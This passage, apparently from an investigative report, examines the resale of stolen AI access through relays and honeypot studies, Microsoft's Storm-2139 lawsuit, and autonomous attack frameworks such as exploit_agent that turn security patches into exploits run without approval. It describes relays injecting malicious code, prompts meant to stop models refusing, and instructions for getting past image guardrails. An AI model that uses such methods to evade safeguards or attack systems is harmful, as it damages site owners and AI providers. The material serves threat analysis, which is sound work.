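Buyers may also have to let a seller change their software. Duggan passed on The Hacker News's summary of a Symantec report about a relay aimed mainly at users in mainland China. According to the summary, the relay reinstalled genuine coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic and then rewrote their settings. Duggan hadn't read the Symantec report and treated the claim as unverified. If the claim is right, a customer could be using the real program with little idea where it was sending requests.

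### Cheap access without stolen keys

Advertisements are easy to find, but they show asking prices, not whether anyone paid them. A listing may be a scam, and the same batch of logins may appear on several sites, so counting listings doesn't measure sales. The advertisements also don't show who the buyers were or why they wanted access. Google's 97 percent figure is the largest discount its researchers found, and the accounts of the interview don't include how many sellers offered it or how long the logins lasted.

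Google's February findings came from English- and Russian-language forums, but much of the trade takes place elsewhere. Unit 42 described a "massive gray market" of transfer stations and attributed it to the high cost of leading models and restrictions on where people can use them. Lenhard found price-comparison sites, affiliate programmes and customer support on the Chinese app WeChat. Ordinary customers can find these sellers, and many of the buyers are programmers and small companies.

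Many sellers get access without breaking into a company. Some open large numbers of accounts to collect free trial credit, then sell access to it. Others pay with stolen cards, or pay for a service, use it, and then get the bank to reverse the payment. Merchants further up the chain supply accounts in bulk and payment cards that pass American and European billing checks. Other sellers route requests through companies' poorly protected support chatbots.

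Most of these methods are still fraud, but different people bear the loss. When an AI company gives trial credit to a thousand invented customers, it bears the cost itself and no other business receives a surprise bill. A person buying access through a relay may not be able to tell this supply from stolen access. Operators can also mix the two, since a gateway program will accept both stolen company keys and keys from trial accounts.

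A low price alone is weak evidence that a reseller uses stolen keys. The relays Lenhard described offered bigger discounts than Jet Night's plan appears to offer compared with a legitimate subscription, and he listed many ways to supply them without taking a company's key. He didn't measure how much of their stock came from each source. GTIG's view of Jet Night is more convincing because GTIG also points to a victim and a bill. The published accounts don't similarly link the 97 percent listings to a particular theft, although Hultquist did describe a trade in stolen logins.

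Smaller discounts can have a more innocent origin. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes people who buy unused AI credits from startups and resell them. A founder with $50,000 of credit and no use for it might be glad to get half its value. Founders forwarded Lenhard messages they had received, including an offer of access at 40 to 50 percent below list price. Sellers in Operation Bizarre Bazaar, however, offered a similar discount on hijacked access.

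Lenhard contacted one broker, who said the account on offer could spend $100,000 a day. The broker sent an address for requests instead of a key and wanted to bill after use. An account with that much capacity might belong to a company with a very large unused credit, or to one that didn't know anyone was selling its access. A buyer couldn't tell which from the address alone.

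## What decoy systems and court records show about the users

Bills and advertisements reveal little about the users, so researchers outside Google have set up honeypots, which are decoy servers or keys that record what attackers do with them. Microsoft has also sued people it accuses of stealing, selling or using its customers' AI access.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Between December 2025 and January 2026, the company Pillar Security ran a honeypot that imitated the AI servers companies accidentally leave open to the internet. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reported 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel traced some of the activity to a reseller whose marketplace offered models from more than 30 providers. They described three linked roles: a scanner that finds open servers, a validator that checks which models each server offers and how good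 the answers are, and the reseller.

The marketplace advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted both PayPal and cryptocurrency. PayPal is a poor choice for customers who want to hide their names, so the reseller probably also wanted to attract bargain hunters.

The link between the validator and the reseller is well supported, because test requests came from the same small block of internet addresses that hosted the marketplace. The scanner's role is less certain. Validation followed public scanning by two to eight hours on average. Cohen and Fogel thought the operators might run their own scanners or might read the results that public scanning services publish. If they used published results, the reseller didn't need a partner to do the scanning.

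The 35,000 sessions also include attacks by other people. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a campaign against servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to files, databases and tools. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed connection between that campaign and the marketplace, so the total overstates the size of the resale operation.

Published accounts also disagree about how long the study lasted. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* described a two-month window, Pillar's overview named only the months in which the study took place, and a longer version of the report gives 40 days. Forty days would mean 875 sessions a day, while an average of 972 implies 36 days. Cohen and Fogel didn't explain the gap. The honeypot might have been offline for a few days, or they might have left a quiet start out of the average. Forty days is the better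 figure because they stated it directly.

Pillar didn't define a "session" either. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) defined it as a series of requests from one internet address and one type of client software, ending after 30 minutes without a new request. If Pillar counted similarly, a scanner that came back once an hour would produce 24 sessions a day, and about 40 such scanners could account for the whole daily average.

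Elzer and colleagues' own results show why such totals can mislead. Their four decoys imitated Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses between June 29 and September 20, 2026. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, while a typical address sent two or three. About 79 percent of the requests were only queries for the server's available models or software version.

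Pillar's study is therefore good evidence of how one reseller looked for AI access. It doesn't show what the reseller's customers did with it.

### How quickly thieves try an exposed key

The servers in Pillar's study didn't need a stolen key. Other researchers have deliberately exposed keys to see how soon someone would try them.

Researchers at the security company Entro posted working Amazon cloud keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that strangers first tried the keys after an average of 17 minutes, and in as little as nine. One thief checked how much the account normally spent, and another listed the AI models it could use. Thieves then tried hundreds of times to get answers from the models, but Entro had blocked the keys from generating anything.

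A security blogger measured a much shorter delay in the summer of 2026. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy web servers that gave fake Amazon credentials to anyone who requested certain files. On August 29, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds. A machine in Brussels did the same on September 3, again within ten seconds.

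The two experiments measured different delays. Entro measured from when it posted a key, so its figure includes the time a thief needed to find the key. The ten-second figure is measured from when the thief had the credential. A program could take a quarter of an hour to find a key and a few seconds to test it.

The speed doesn't show what the thief wanted. The machines in Tokyo and Brussels both tried Amazon's cheapest text model, but every request failed because the credentials were decoys. hrbrmstr thought the thief might want keys to resell, free use of the models, or a way to learn what else each credential could open. Not everyone who steals a cloud key wants AI. Another group took credentials from the same blogger's decoys and checked the accounts' limits for sending email and text messages.

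Thieves have good reason to use exposed keys quickly, because the keys often stop working. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein (2026) searched files uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and found 647 keys for AI services. About 99.5 percent no longer worked. Many of the files were old, and Fishbein suspected that AI providers search VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel them.

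### From sexual role-play to coding agents

According to Krebs on Security (2024), the security company Permiso investigated stolen Amazon keys in 2024 and found that none of the affected customers had turned on full logging, which would have recorded what the thieves asked the models. Permiso then leaked one of its own keys on GitHub with logging turned on.

Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that strangers tried the key within minutes of its appearance on June 25, 2024, but heavy use didn't begin until August 5. Over two days, Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful calls to AI models, almost all of them for sexual role-play with invented characters. A small share involved the sexual exploitation of children. Amazon blocked the use about 35 hours after the surge began.

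Nearly all the calls came from a single internet address in Moldova. Permiso concluded that someone was running a role-play chat service on the stolen access, but couldn't identify the service. The 75,000 calls are strong evidence of what that service's customers wanted, but weak evidence about other users of stolen keys. If the operator of a hacking tool had used the key heavily instead, the same experiment could have recorded tens of thousands of attack requests.

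Logging may also have affected who used the key. Permiso noted that one popular relay program checks whether an account is recording prompts and, by default, doesn't use the key if it is. Anyone running that program with its default settings would have avoided the honeypot.

The study is also more than two years old. Models have since become far better at long programming tasks, which gives people more reason to steal access for coding, including the coding that hackers do.

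Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring current use in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where people share API access, as Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reported. People used the key to generate 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens. The traffic included more than seven sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the 100 million tokens would cost about $1,000.

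The researchers also set up poorly protected relays as decoys on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. Intruders from 147 addresses tried to use them more than 40,000 times, and other services later began routing requests through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and 440 Codex sessions across 398 projects or machines.

That spread suggests many separate users, unlike the single chat service behind most of Permiso's data. Ordinary programming is the most likely explanation for most of the sessions, since Codex is a programming tool and so many projects were involved. But a session count can't show whether someone was building an online shop or writing malware. Liu and colleagues' users also came from Chinese groups that trade and share AI access, and customers of a Russian-language hacking forum might behave differently.

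In 401 of the 440 sessions, the coding agent was running in what programmers call "YOLO mode", which lets it carry out commands without asking for approval each time. This gives the agent some autonomy, but far less than an AI system that attacks strangers' computers on its own would have. Many programmers choose the setting because approving every command is tedious.

This setting is also dangerous to combine with an untrustworthy relay. The researchers tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. Nine, including one paid service, inserted malicious code into the answers they passed back. Seventeen used or tried decoy Amazon credentials that the researchers had sent through them, and one relay's operator took cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet. The decoy relays' traffic contained 99 of their users' credentials, which a malicious operator could have stolen.

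### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Honeypots record users' activity but seldom their identities. Microsoft has tried to identify both sellers and users in a lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited content. It sued unnamed defendants in federal court in Virginia that December. By January 10, 2025, a judge had authorised the company to seize a website it considered central to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

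Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on February 27, named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft alleged that the group had systematically stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but it didn't know exactly how the group had obtained all of them.

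The alleged scheme had makers, providers and users. The makers wrote a program with a simple page where customers could request images, and a relay that passed each request to Microsoft's service with a stolen key attached. The providers ran versions of the relay and supplied access. Microsoft linked Yadegarnia to the image program and the other three men to versions of the relay. Some versions could also reach other companies' AI services, and Yuen's allegedly used what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

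Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reported that members of the group sold the access along with detailed instructions for making harmful images. According to the complaint, the defendants generated thousands of such images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. A chart in Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) marks the users with the flags of eight countries, including Argentina and Russia.

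The complaint also covers seven users whose real names Microsoft didn't know. Microsoft accused four of them of making sexual images of celebrities. The other three, who appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, allegedly accessed the service unlawfully but didn't seem to have made anything that broke its terms of use. They could have made the same images with a legitimate paid account.

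Four out of seven is not a useful estimate of how many customers make harmful images, because Microsoft's investigation began with prohibited content and so was more likely to find people who produced it. The case was also unlikely to reveal hackers, because it centred on DALL-E, an image generator that is no help in finding software flaws.

The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that Microsoft identified two more people, in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names. Microsoft linked the person in Illinois to the relay program and dropped its claims against them for the time being, to avoid complications if a criminal case ran alongside the civil one.

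The status of the lawsuit in late 2026 is unclear. There is no known judgment on the allegations, so the complaint is still one side's account. Microsoft's description of the traffic carries some weight because the company has its own service's records, but its identification of the people behind the aliases is harder for outsiders to check. If defendants abroad never respond, a court may be able to rule for Microsoft without a trial that tests the evidence.

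The lawsuit seems to support Permiso's finding that people wanted stolen access for sexual content, but the two investigations may have observed overlapping groups of people. Both concern the summer of 2024 and describe the same relay program, which circulated in online communities devoted to AI role-play. If the groups did overlap, the agreement between the investigations is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

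### How much of the use is for cyberattacks

There is evidence that some people try to carry out cyberattacks using AI that someone else pays for. None of these researchers measured what share of stolen AI access goes to such attacks, and neither Microsoft's complaint nor the published accounts of Google's findings give a figure.

Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who connected to the lab's honeypots on March 19 and 20, 2026. One sent the instructions for Strix, an AI agent that searches for weaknesses in computer systems, and directed it at a French auction site. Security testers use such agents with the system owner's permission, but a tester with permission would have little reason to run one on a stranger's server. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt before the agent could finish.

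Another operator loaded HexStrike AI, a collection of 150 hacking tools that a model can control, but didn't give it a target. The third connected Codex and supplied instructions meant to stop the model from refusing requests. Zenity thought this operator wanted to learn how websites' protections worked, but the operator sent only test messages such as "hello".

All three used servers that Zenity had left open, so none needed a stolen key. The cases show that people look for free AI to run hacking tools, and a stolen key could serve the same purpose. They don't show how common this is, because Zenity didn't report how many other people used its honeypots or what they wanted.

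Elzer and colleagues reported that their decoys received roughly 56,000 requests to process text, more than half of which were simple sums. Only 51 asked for code, and 19, or about 0.03 percent, asked for harmful material such as instructions for making illegal drugs. That share is not an estimate of criminal use, because the decoys had no AI model behind them. They could give only prepared answers, so anyone with real work to do would soon have left.

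Most of the requests probably came from programs checking whether the server worked. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) found that question repeated many times in honeypot records and interpreted it as a search for open models to use.

Some visitors to the Danish decoys tried to attack them, for example by installing software to mine cryptocurrency. A count of "attacks" on a decoy can easily mix these attacks on an AI server with attacks carried out using AI. Another 172 sets of instructions told the decoy to pretend to be a more capable model. A reseller trying to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one might do that, though it isn't clear from the requests whether a reseller sent them.

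Honeypots and lawsuits also miss different people. An open server mostly attracts programs that try every address they can find, and customers of a careful reseller may never connect to one. A lawsuit can name users, but only those a company identifies and decides to sue.

Even with complete records, the hackers' share would depend on whether researchers counted people or tokens. The first of Zenity's operators sent a prompt of about 140,000 characters, or roughly 35,000 tokens, that called for at least 2,000 steps. An agent normally sends its instructions again at every step, so a full run would have processed some 70 million tokens, not counting anything it found on the auction site. A role-play customer who sends 100 messages of 2,000 tokens each uses 200,000 tokens. One attacker could therefore use as many tokens as 350 such customers, and hackers could be a tiny minority of buyers while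 using a large part of the stolen access.

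## What Google found on the autonomous attackers' server

Zenity's honeypots recorded little beyond the attackers' opening requests, because the attackers were trying to use someone else's model. Google's analysts saw far more of one attacker's equipment because the attacker had left a server open to the internet. Bayard (2026) wrote in *Google a découvert des agents IA pirates à l'assaut de plusieurs sites* that the investigation began with this mistake.

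The machine was a staging server, where attackers keep their tools and collect what they steal. Besides exploit_agent and data from victims, it contained scripts for guessing passwords and exploring a victim's internal network. Other scripts planted webshells, small hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells.

### From a security patch to an attack

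When developers fix a security flaw in a web application, they publish new code, and anyone with the old code can see which lines changed. If the new version adds a check, the lack of that check was probably the flaw. Security researchers have long made these comparisons by hand.

exploit_agent does it continuously, with several AI agents working together. It compares popular web applications before and after each patch, infers what the patch fixed, writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and runs it. The patch protects only the sites that have installed it, so the targets are the ones that haven't.

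The attacker therefore doesn't need a zero-day, a flaw that the developer doesn't yet know about. Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told reporters that working backwards from a patch is much easier than looking for a zero-day. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports Google's explanation that a patch leaves a model only a limited amount of material to search.

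The method doesn't work on sites that update promptly, and many of the changes in an update have nothing to do with security. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, reports that Google also mentioned analyses of Spectra, an add-on for WordPress websites. Lazzaroni notes that such analyses don't prove Spectra had an exploitable flaw.

### What ran without a person

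Google claims that attackers used AI to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, one of four analysts who wrote the November report for Google Threat Intelligence Group, said this included finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations without permission.

Otto's description, with no human involved at any stage, goes further. An intrusion usually continues after the attacker gets in, and neither Google's phrase nor Vanderlee's list covers that part. The published findings support a narrower division of work:

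| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Setting up the system and connecting the models | the operator |
| Supplying API keys | the operator |
| Choosing which applications to watch | unknown |
| Comparing the code before and after a patch | exploit_agent |
| Inferring the flaw | exploit_agent |
| Writing the exploit | exploit_agent |
| Choosing the targets | unknown |
| Running the exploit | exploit_agent, without asking for approval |
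| Exploring networks, planting webshells and taking data | scripts on the server, but it is unclear who or what started them |

A person probably helped choose the targets. The victims' data on the server pointed mainly to France, whereas a program that attacked every outdated website it could find would hit sites in many countries. Somebody may have given exploit_agent a list of targets or a rule for choosing them, although the data might cover only part of what it did.

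The operator could make these decisions once, in advance, and then leave the system running as new patches came out. Earlier tools needed someone to start each attack or approve the risky steps. Without that need for supervision, one person could run many more attacks.

### The models and the key file

exploit_agent used several models. Some were frontier models, the most capable ones that AI companies offer, which it reached through outside providers. Others ran locally, on hardware that the operator controlled. The press accounts don't name any of the models or explain which of them did which step.

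An operator might combine commercial and local models to save money or to get around refusals. Comparing two versions of a program is ordinary work for a coding assistant, so a commercial model would be unlikely to refuse it. A local model could then write the exploit without the commercial provider seeing it. Nothing published shows that this operator divided the work that way.

The outside models needed the API keys requested in the Russian-language configuration file. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes more of the file, including a comment that the keys were for an "exploit_agent pilot". The word "pilot" suggests the operator still considered the system a trial.

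The file's instruction, which Riley quoted as "right here, not in the chat", sounds like the work of an AI coding assistant, since these assistants often warn users not to paste secret keys into a conversation. The operator may have built or installed exploit_agent with an assistant's help, but this is a guess from one short phrase that a careful human programmer could also have written.

None of the accounts of exploit_agent states where the keys came from or who was paying for them. Providers can normally tell, so Google or another AI company may know more than it has published.

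### A Russian-speaking operator and French targets

The evidence that the operator spoke Russian consists of comments in the code. Information Age reported Google's conclusion as a suggestion that a Russian speaker may have "developed and/or operated" the framework. If one person wrote the framework and another used it, the comments could be evidence only of the writer's language.

Bayard thought the attackers might come from Russia, but Russian is also widely spoken in Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and other countries. Attackers can also plant comments in a foreign language to mislead investigators. Even if an AI assistant wrote these comments, they would be some evidence about the operator, because assistants usually answer in the language the user writes in.

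Google did not name a criminal group or a state. Investigators usually link an attack to a known group by looking for something it shares with earlier attacks, such as a server, a piece of malware or an unusual habit. They also need some sign of who gave the orders before they can blame a government. The press accounts of exploit_agent include no evidence of either kind.

Technical records from victims suggested that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. These targets don't make clear whether the operator was spying for a foreign government or seeking money. An intelligence service might want access to news sites, but it would have a less obvious reason to target entertainment sites. All three kinds of site often hold customers' or students' personal data, which criminals can sell.

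One server is weak evidence for Bayard's claim that France was in the front line, since another operator's server might have pointed to Brazil or Japan. Lazzaroni mentioned other recent French incidents, some of which affected 25 of the country's 30 regional education authorities between July and September 2026, but warned that nothing showed AI agents had carried them out.

### Break-ins and attempts

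The stolen data on the server is good evidence that somebody had broken into at least some of the victims' systems, but weaker evidence that exploit_agent did it. An operator could have used the password-guessing scripts that were also on the server, or bought the data from someone else.

Vanderlee's statement is the best evidence that the automated attacks worked, because she described the exploitation as a way "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Arghire's (2026) headline, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, also describes the attacks as real, though a real attack can still fail. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more cautious, telling Information Age that the system was set up to go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in".

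According to Lazzaroni, Google did not name the victims or confirm that every target had been compromised. The press accounts don't give the number of victims, a success rate or an example of a flaw that exploit_agent used to get in. It is reasonable to accept, on Vanderlee's word, that some automated break-ins happened, but there is no basis for estimating how many.

### Two figures that don't count autonomous attacks

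Coverage of the November report also described a rise in exploited zero-days. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Markovic traced the August and 2025 figures to a September analysis by Google, which also found that disclosures and exploits had nearly doubled between January and August.

The count includes every zero-day that investigators caught attackers using, whether or not AI helped. A rise could come from more attacks, better detection or both. August is a single month, while Google's figure for 2025 is an average that smooths out unusually bad months.

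exploit_agent would add little to this count however successful it was. Its method starts with a patch, and once a developer has published a patch, the flaw is no longer a zero-day. If more attackers adopted the same method, the number of break-ins could rise sharply while the number of zero-days stayed the same.

The other figure concerns PHP, a programming language used on a large share of the world's websites. After developers patched two PHP flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reported that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them. A count of these pieces of code doesn't show how many attacks took place or whether a person launched them.

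The PHP episode still helps in judging exploit_agent. It shows that a model can easily produce a convincing exploit that does not work, so a system that writes and runs exploits by itself may fail most of the time. But a failure hardly sets such a system back, because it can try again or move to another site. A defender may have to spend hours checking whether a published exploit is real.

### CAIRN, PentAGI and the PaperCut break-ins

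Google also found attackers using AI frameworks that anyone can download and that are meant for authorised security testing, like the Strix tool seen in Zenity's honeypot. One attacker used CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another customised PentAGI and used it between late August and early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for flaws.

In these cases, a person ran the operation and AI automated particular steps. The attacker scanned for weaknesses in Asia, but the scanning alone doesn't show that they got in anywhere. Google said such frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", because an agent that tries everything leaves many traces for defenders to find.

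Lazzaroni described an earlier Mandiant investigation of ARTEX, another framework of this kind, in which attackers got deep into a victim's systems in 15 minutes. At one point, ARTEX produced 27 recorded events in 23 seconds while testing its permissions in an Amazon cloud account. The FBI warned about ARTEX on November 13.

The evidence of successful break-ins is much better for the August campaign against PaperCut, a program organisations use to manage and charge for printing. Attackers were exploiting two PaperCut flaws as zero-days in late August. Security researchers used AI to write their own working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public.

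Three days later, on August 31, a much larger wave began. GreyNoise, a security company that runs a worldwide network of decoy sensors, described it in *Agents Gone Wild*. A "likely Russian-speaking" attacker used AI to develop exploits and tested them in a private lab containing the vulnerable software. At the same time, the attacker used an internet-scanning service to list targets.

The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to compromise more than 440 PaperCut servers (The Hacker News, *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances*, 2026). The servers belonged to 395 organisations in 48 countries (Markovic, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, 2026). GreyNoise found that the attacker breached 11 organisations within 26 seconds, which implies that many agents were working at once. Riley added that one break-in led to full control of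 the victim's network within minutes.

*AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026) reported that nearly half of the servers were tied to educational organisations. The published accounts don't link this operation to exploit_agent, although exploit_agent's operator was also interested in education and may also have spoken Russian. Schools and universities have an obvious use for software that charges for printing, which could explain the PaperCut victims even if the attacker had no special interest in education.

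The PaperCut attacker also seems to have been more closely involved than exploit_agent's operator. GreyNoise described a person who picked one product, prepared to attack it and then released the agents, whereas exploit_agent's operator built something meant to start again with every new patch. The PaperCut campaign therefore has the most confirmed victims but is a weaker example of full autonomy than exploit_agent, which has no published number of victims.

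### Whether exploit_agent was the first

The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* made the broadest version of the claim. Whether it is true depends on what counts as autonomous, and several earlier cases come close to qualifying.

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to look for flaws, develop tools, collect credentials and explore the systems it broke into. According to Lazzaroni, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people stepped in for a few important decisions.

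By Anthropic's account, the Chinese campaign was not fully automated. The percentage may overstate how autonomous it was, because one decision about whether to break in can matter more than a thousand routine scans. The campaign needed someone to be available while it was under way, whereas people made the important decisions for exploit_agent before the attacks began, as far as the evidence shows.

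In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group announced a different first, a zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the exploit could bypass the second login check in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to launch the attack themselves against many victims, but their errors probably interfered.

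Google's September tracker included a large credential theft that attackers built and launched with AI agents in under six hours, CyberInsider reported. Google said at the time that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. Its November claim is more credible because it uses this earlier distinction rather than one invented to fit exploit_agent.

Bayard cited research by the security company CrowdStrike on four other gangs that had handed their attacks over to AI in recent months. Those gangs would challenge Google's claim only if their systems also chose and launched exploits without a person's approval, and Bayard mentioned them too briefly to establish whether they did.

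Otto pointed to a case from the summer, before Google's announcement, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The case counts if any break-in by an AI system does, but Google's wording excludes it because Google was writing about threat actors, meaning people or groups who set out to attack others.

Vanderlee's version of the claim is the easiest to defend because she called exploit_agent "the first example that we identified", which allows for earlier ones that nobody noticed. Google learned of this system because its operator forgot to close off a server, and a more careful operator could have been running something similar for months.

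## Does stolen access supply autonomous attacks?

exploit_agent reached some of its models with API keys, but Google hasn't published where the keys came from. The wider claim that stolen AI access supplies automated attacks therefore depends on other cases. It combines four premises:

1. Stolen AI access is plentiful.
2. Automated attacks need paid models or a lot of compute.
3. Attackers use stolen access for this instead of other sources.
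4. A cheaper supply leads to more attacks, or larger ones.

The evidence that stolen access is plentiful is good. The evidence that it has increased the number of attacks is thin.

### How much stolen access there is

Between April 5 and May 23, 2026, an operation called Zerofot collected 2,975 working keys and other credentials from 1,742 victims' machines, or about 60 a day. They included Gemini, OpenAI and Anthropic credentials, as well as Amazon keys and server logins, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*, which reported Gambit Security's findings. The article didn't give the number of AI keys, which may have been a small part of the total.

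Zerofot's software tested each credential with the service it belonged to, so the figure is more useful than a count of leaked keys. Nearly all of the leaked keys no longer worked when Fishbein checked them.

Attackers can also use unsecured servers. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), a Sysdig investigation, cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet in more than 130 countries. Many of their models are probably too small for difficult work. But Fishbein scanned about 4,500 machines running various AI programs and found gateways that held companies' live keys to commercial models. One gateway listed 35 models from several providers.

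Access can be plentiful and still fall short of demand. According to Mitchell, Google saw a sharp rise in demand for logins to Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin, which may help explain why account prices rose in 2026.

### What an automated attack needs

Some criminal work needs only a small model. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) described EvilTokens, a phishing service that breaks into email accounts and uses AI to find payments worth diverting. The service reads up to 5,000 stolen emails with an open-weight Llama model small enough to run on a good home computer. A larger Llama model writes the fraudulent messages, and one of OpenAI's cheaper models translates emails for the criminals.

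Finding and exploiting software flaws is harder and depends much more on the choice of model. According to Check Point Research, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits on a set of Firefox browser tests, while the newer Claude Mythos produced 181 on the same set. An attacker can't match the stronger model's results by running the weaker one a little longer.

Using a capable model for an attack isn't necessarily very expensive. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person used Claude Code to break into nine Mexican government agencies, and a second commercial model to analyse the data. Records that investigators recovered from the attacker's servers contained 1,088 prompts, which led the AI to carry out 5,317 commands.

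Check Point Research gave no cost for the campaign, but it can be roughly estimated. If each command used 50,000 tokens, the total would be about 266 million tokens, or $2,700 at the illustrative price of $10 per million. Even at three times that figure, the AI would have cost about $900 per agency, which many criminals could afford without stolen access.

An attacker would pay much more to send agents against a hundred thousand websites than against a few chosen victims. The premise that automated attacks need a lot of compute is therefore more plausible for mass attacks than for targeted ones.

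### The six-hour credential theft

In the closest case in Google's reports, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, probably for money. SiliconANGLE reported that the attacker then built a group of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected credentials and fixed their own errors. They also kept changing the internet addresses they used, with no operator involved.

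Autonomous AI agents took thousands of third-party credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported that this time included planning, building and running the operation.

The attacker certainly used stolen resources, because the operation ran from the victim's cloud. Its traffic came from the victim's internet addresses, which made it look legitimate. But the model didn't necessarily run there. A coding chatbot normally sends its requests to an AI company's servers, and the company bills an account for the answers. No published report identifies the owner of that account, who could have been the attacker, the victim or someone else.

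In the April break-in through a GitHub credential, by contrast, the intruder turned on AI services at the victim's expense, but no report names a target that the agents attacked. Neither case links stolen model access to a known attack.

It is also unclear whether the six-hour theft produced any AI keys. It would be unsurprising if the thousands of stolen credentials included some, but the accounts don't mention any. CyberInsider described a separate case in which Google found an exposed server running "Recon", a platform that used AI agents to look for targets. Its dashboard could organise and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for AI services.

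Commenting on the six-hour theft, Hultquist said he expected criminals to choose attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", according to The Hacker News. CyberInsider reported that Google's researchers found the agents' speed and independence more significant than their methods, which were familiar. A cheaper account with the same chatbot would not have made the agents faster.

### A hacking tool on someone else's server

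Clark documented a much clearer link between stolen compute and automated hacking. On June 12, 2026, Sysdig's researchers saw someone using an unprotected Ollama server to run the model behind a hacking tool they named VAPT. The tool identifies the software on a target, matches it to known flaws, writes exploits and tries to break in. It then searches for passwords and ways to gain more control. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so the researchers could read most of its design.

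In this case, the server's owner had left it open without a password, and nobody stole an API key. The owner paid only to keep the server running, and there was no token bill.

The tool had also requested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Ollama doesn't provide. Clark concluded that the tool's operator had taken software that could use a paid service and pointed it at a free server. This is good evidence that people replace paid access with stolen access when they can.

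However, the operator attacked only practice targets. At first, these were made-up applications on a private network. Two days later, the tool moved to addresses that HackTheBox, a training service for security testers, uses for its exercises. The researchers watched about 15 hours of activity in four sessions and saw no public targets. The tool was also unfinished, as the operator was still adding stages and rewriting instructions.

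Clark acknowledged that the operator's intention was "still unclear" and that the tool could have legitimate uses, although taking someone else's compute is illegal either way. A student training as a security tester might leave much the same traces, so Clark's phrase "captured attack" is too strong if it implies there was a victim.

A month earlier, Sysdig had documented an AI agent that started from one known flaw and reached an internal database in four moves. The agent's model ran outside the researchers' view, so they couldn't tell who was paying for it. Like Google's two cases, Sysdig's two investigations don't show whether stolen access supplies autonomous attacks.

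In October, Bitsight found that stolen API keys powered an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. This is the best evidence that stolen access to commercial models powers such tools, but it doesn't show how many customers the tool has or how many attacks it has carried out.

### Where attackers get AI access instead

Stealing AI keys and using them are separate activities, as a platform called Bissa Scanner shows. It exploited a flaw in websites built with a popular programming framework, made more than 900 confirmed break-ins, and searched the victims' configuration files for keys to at least eight AI providers. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reported that the operation also had a system for checking stolen access.

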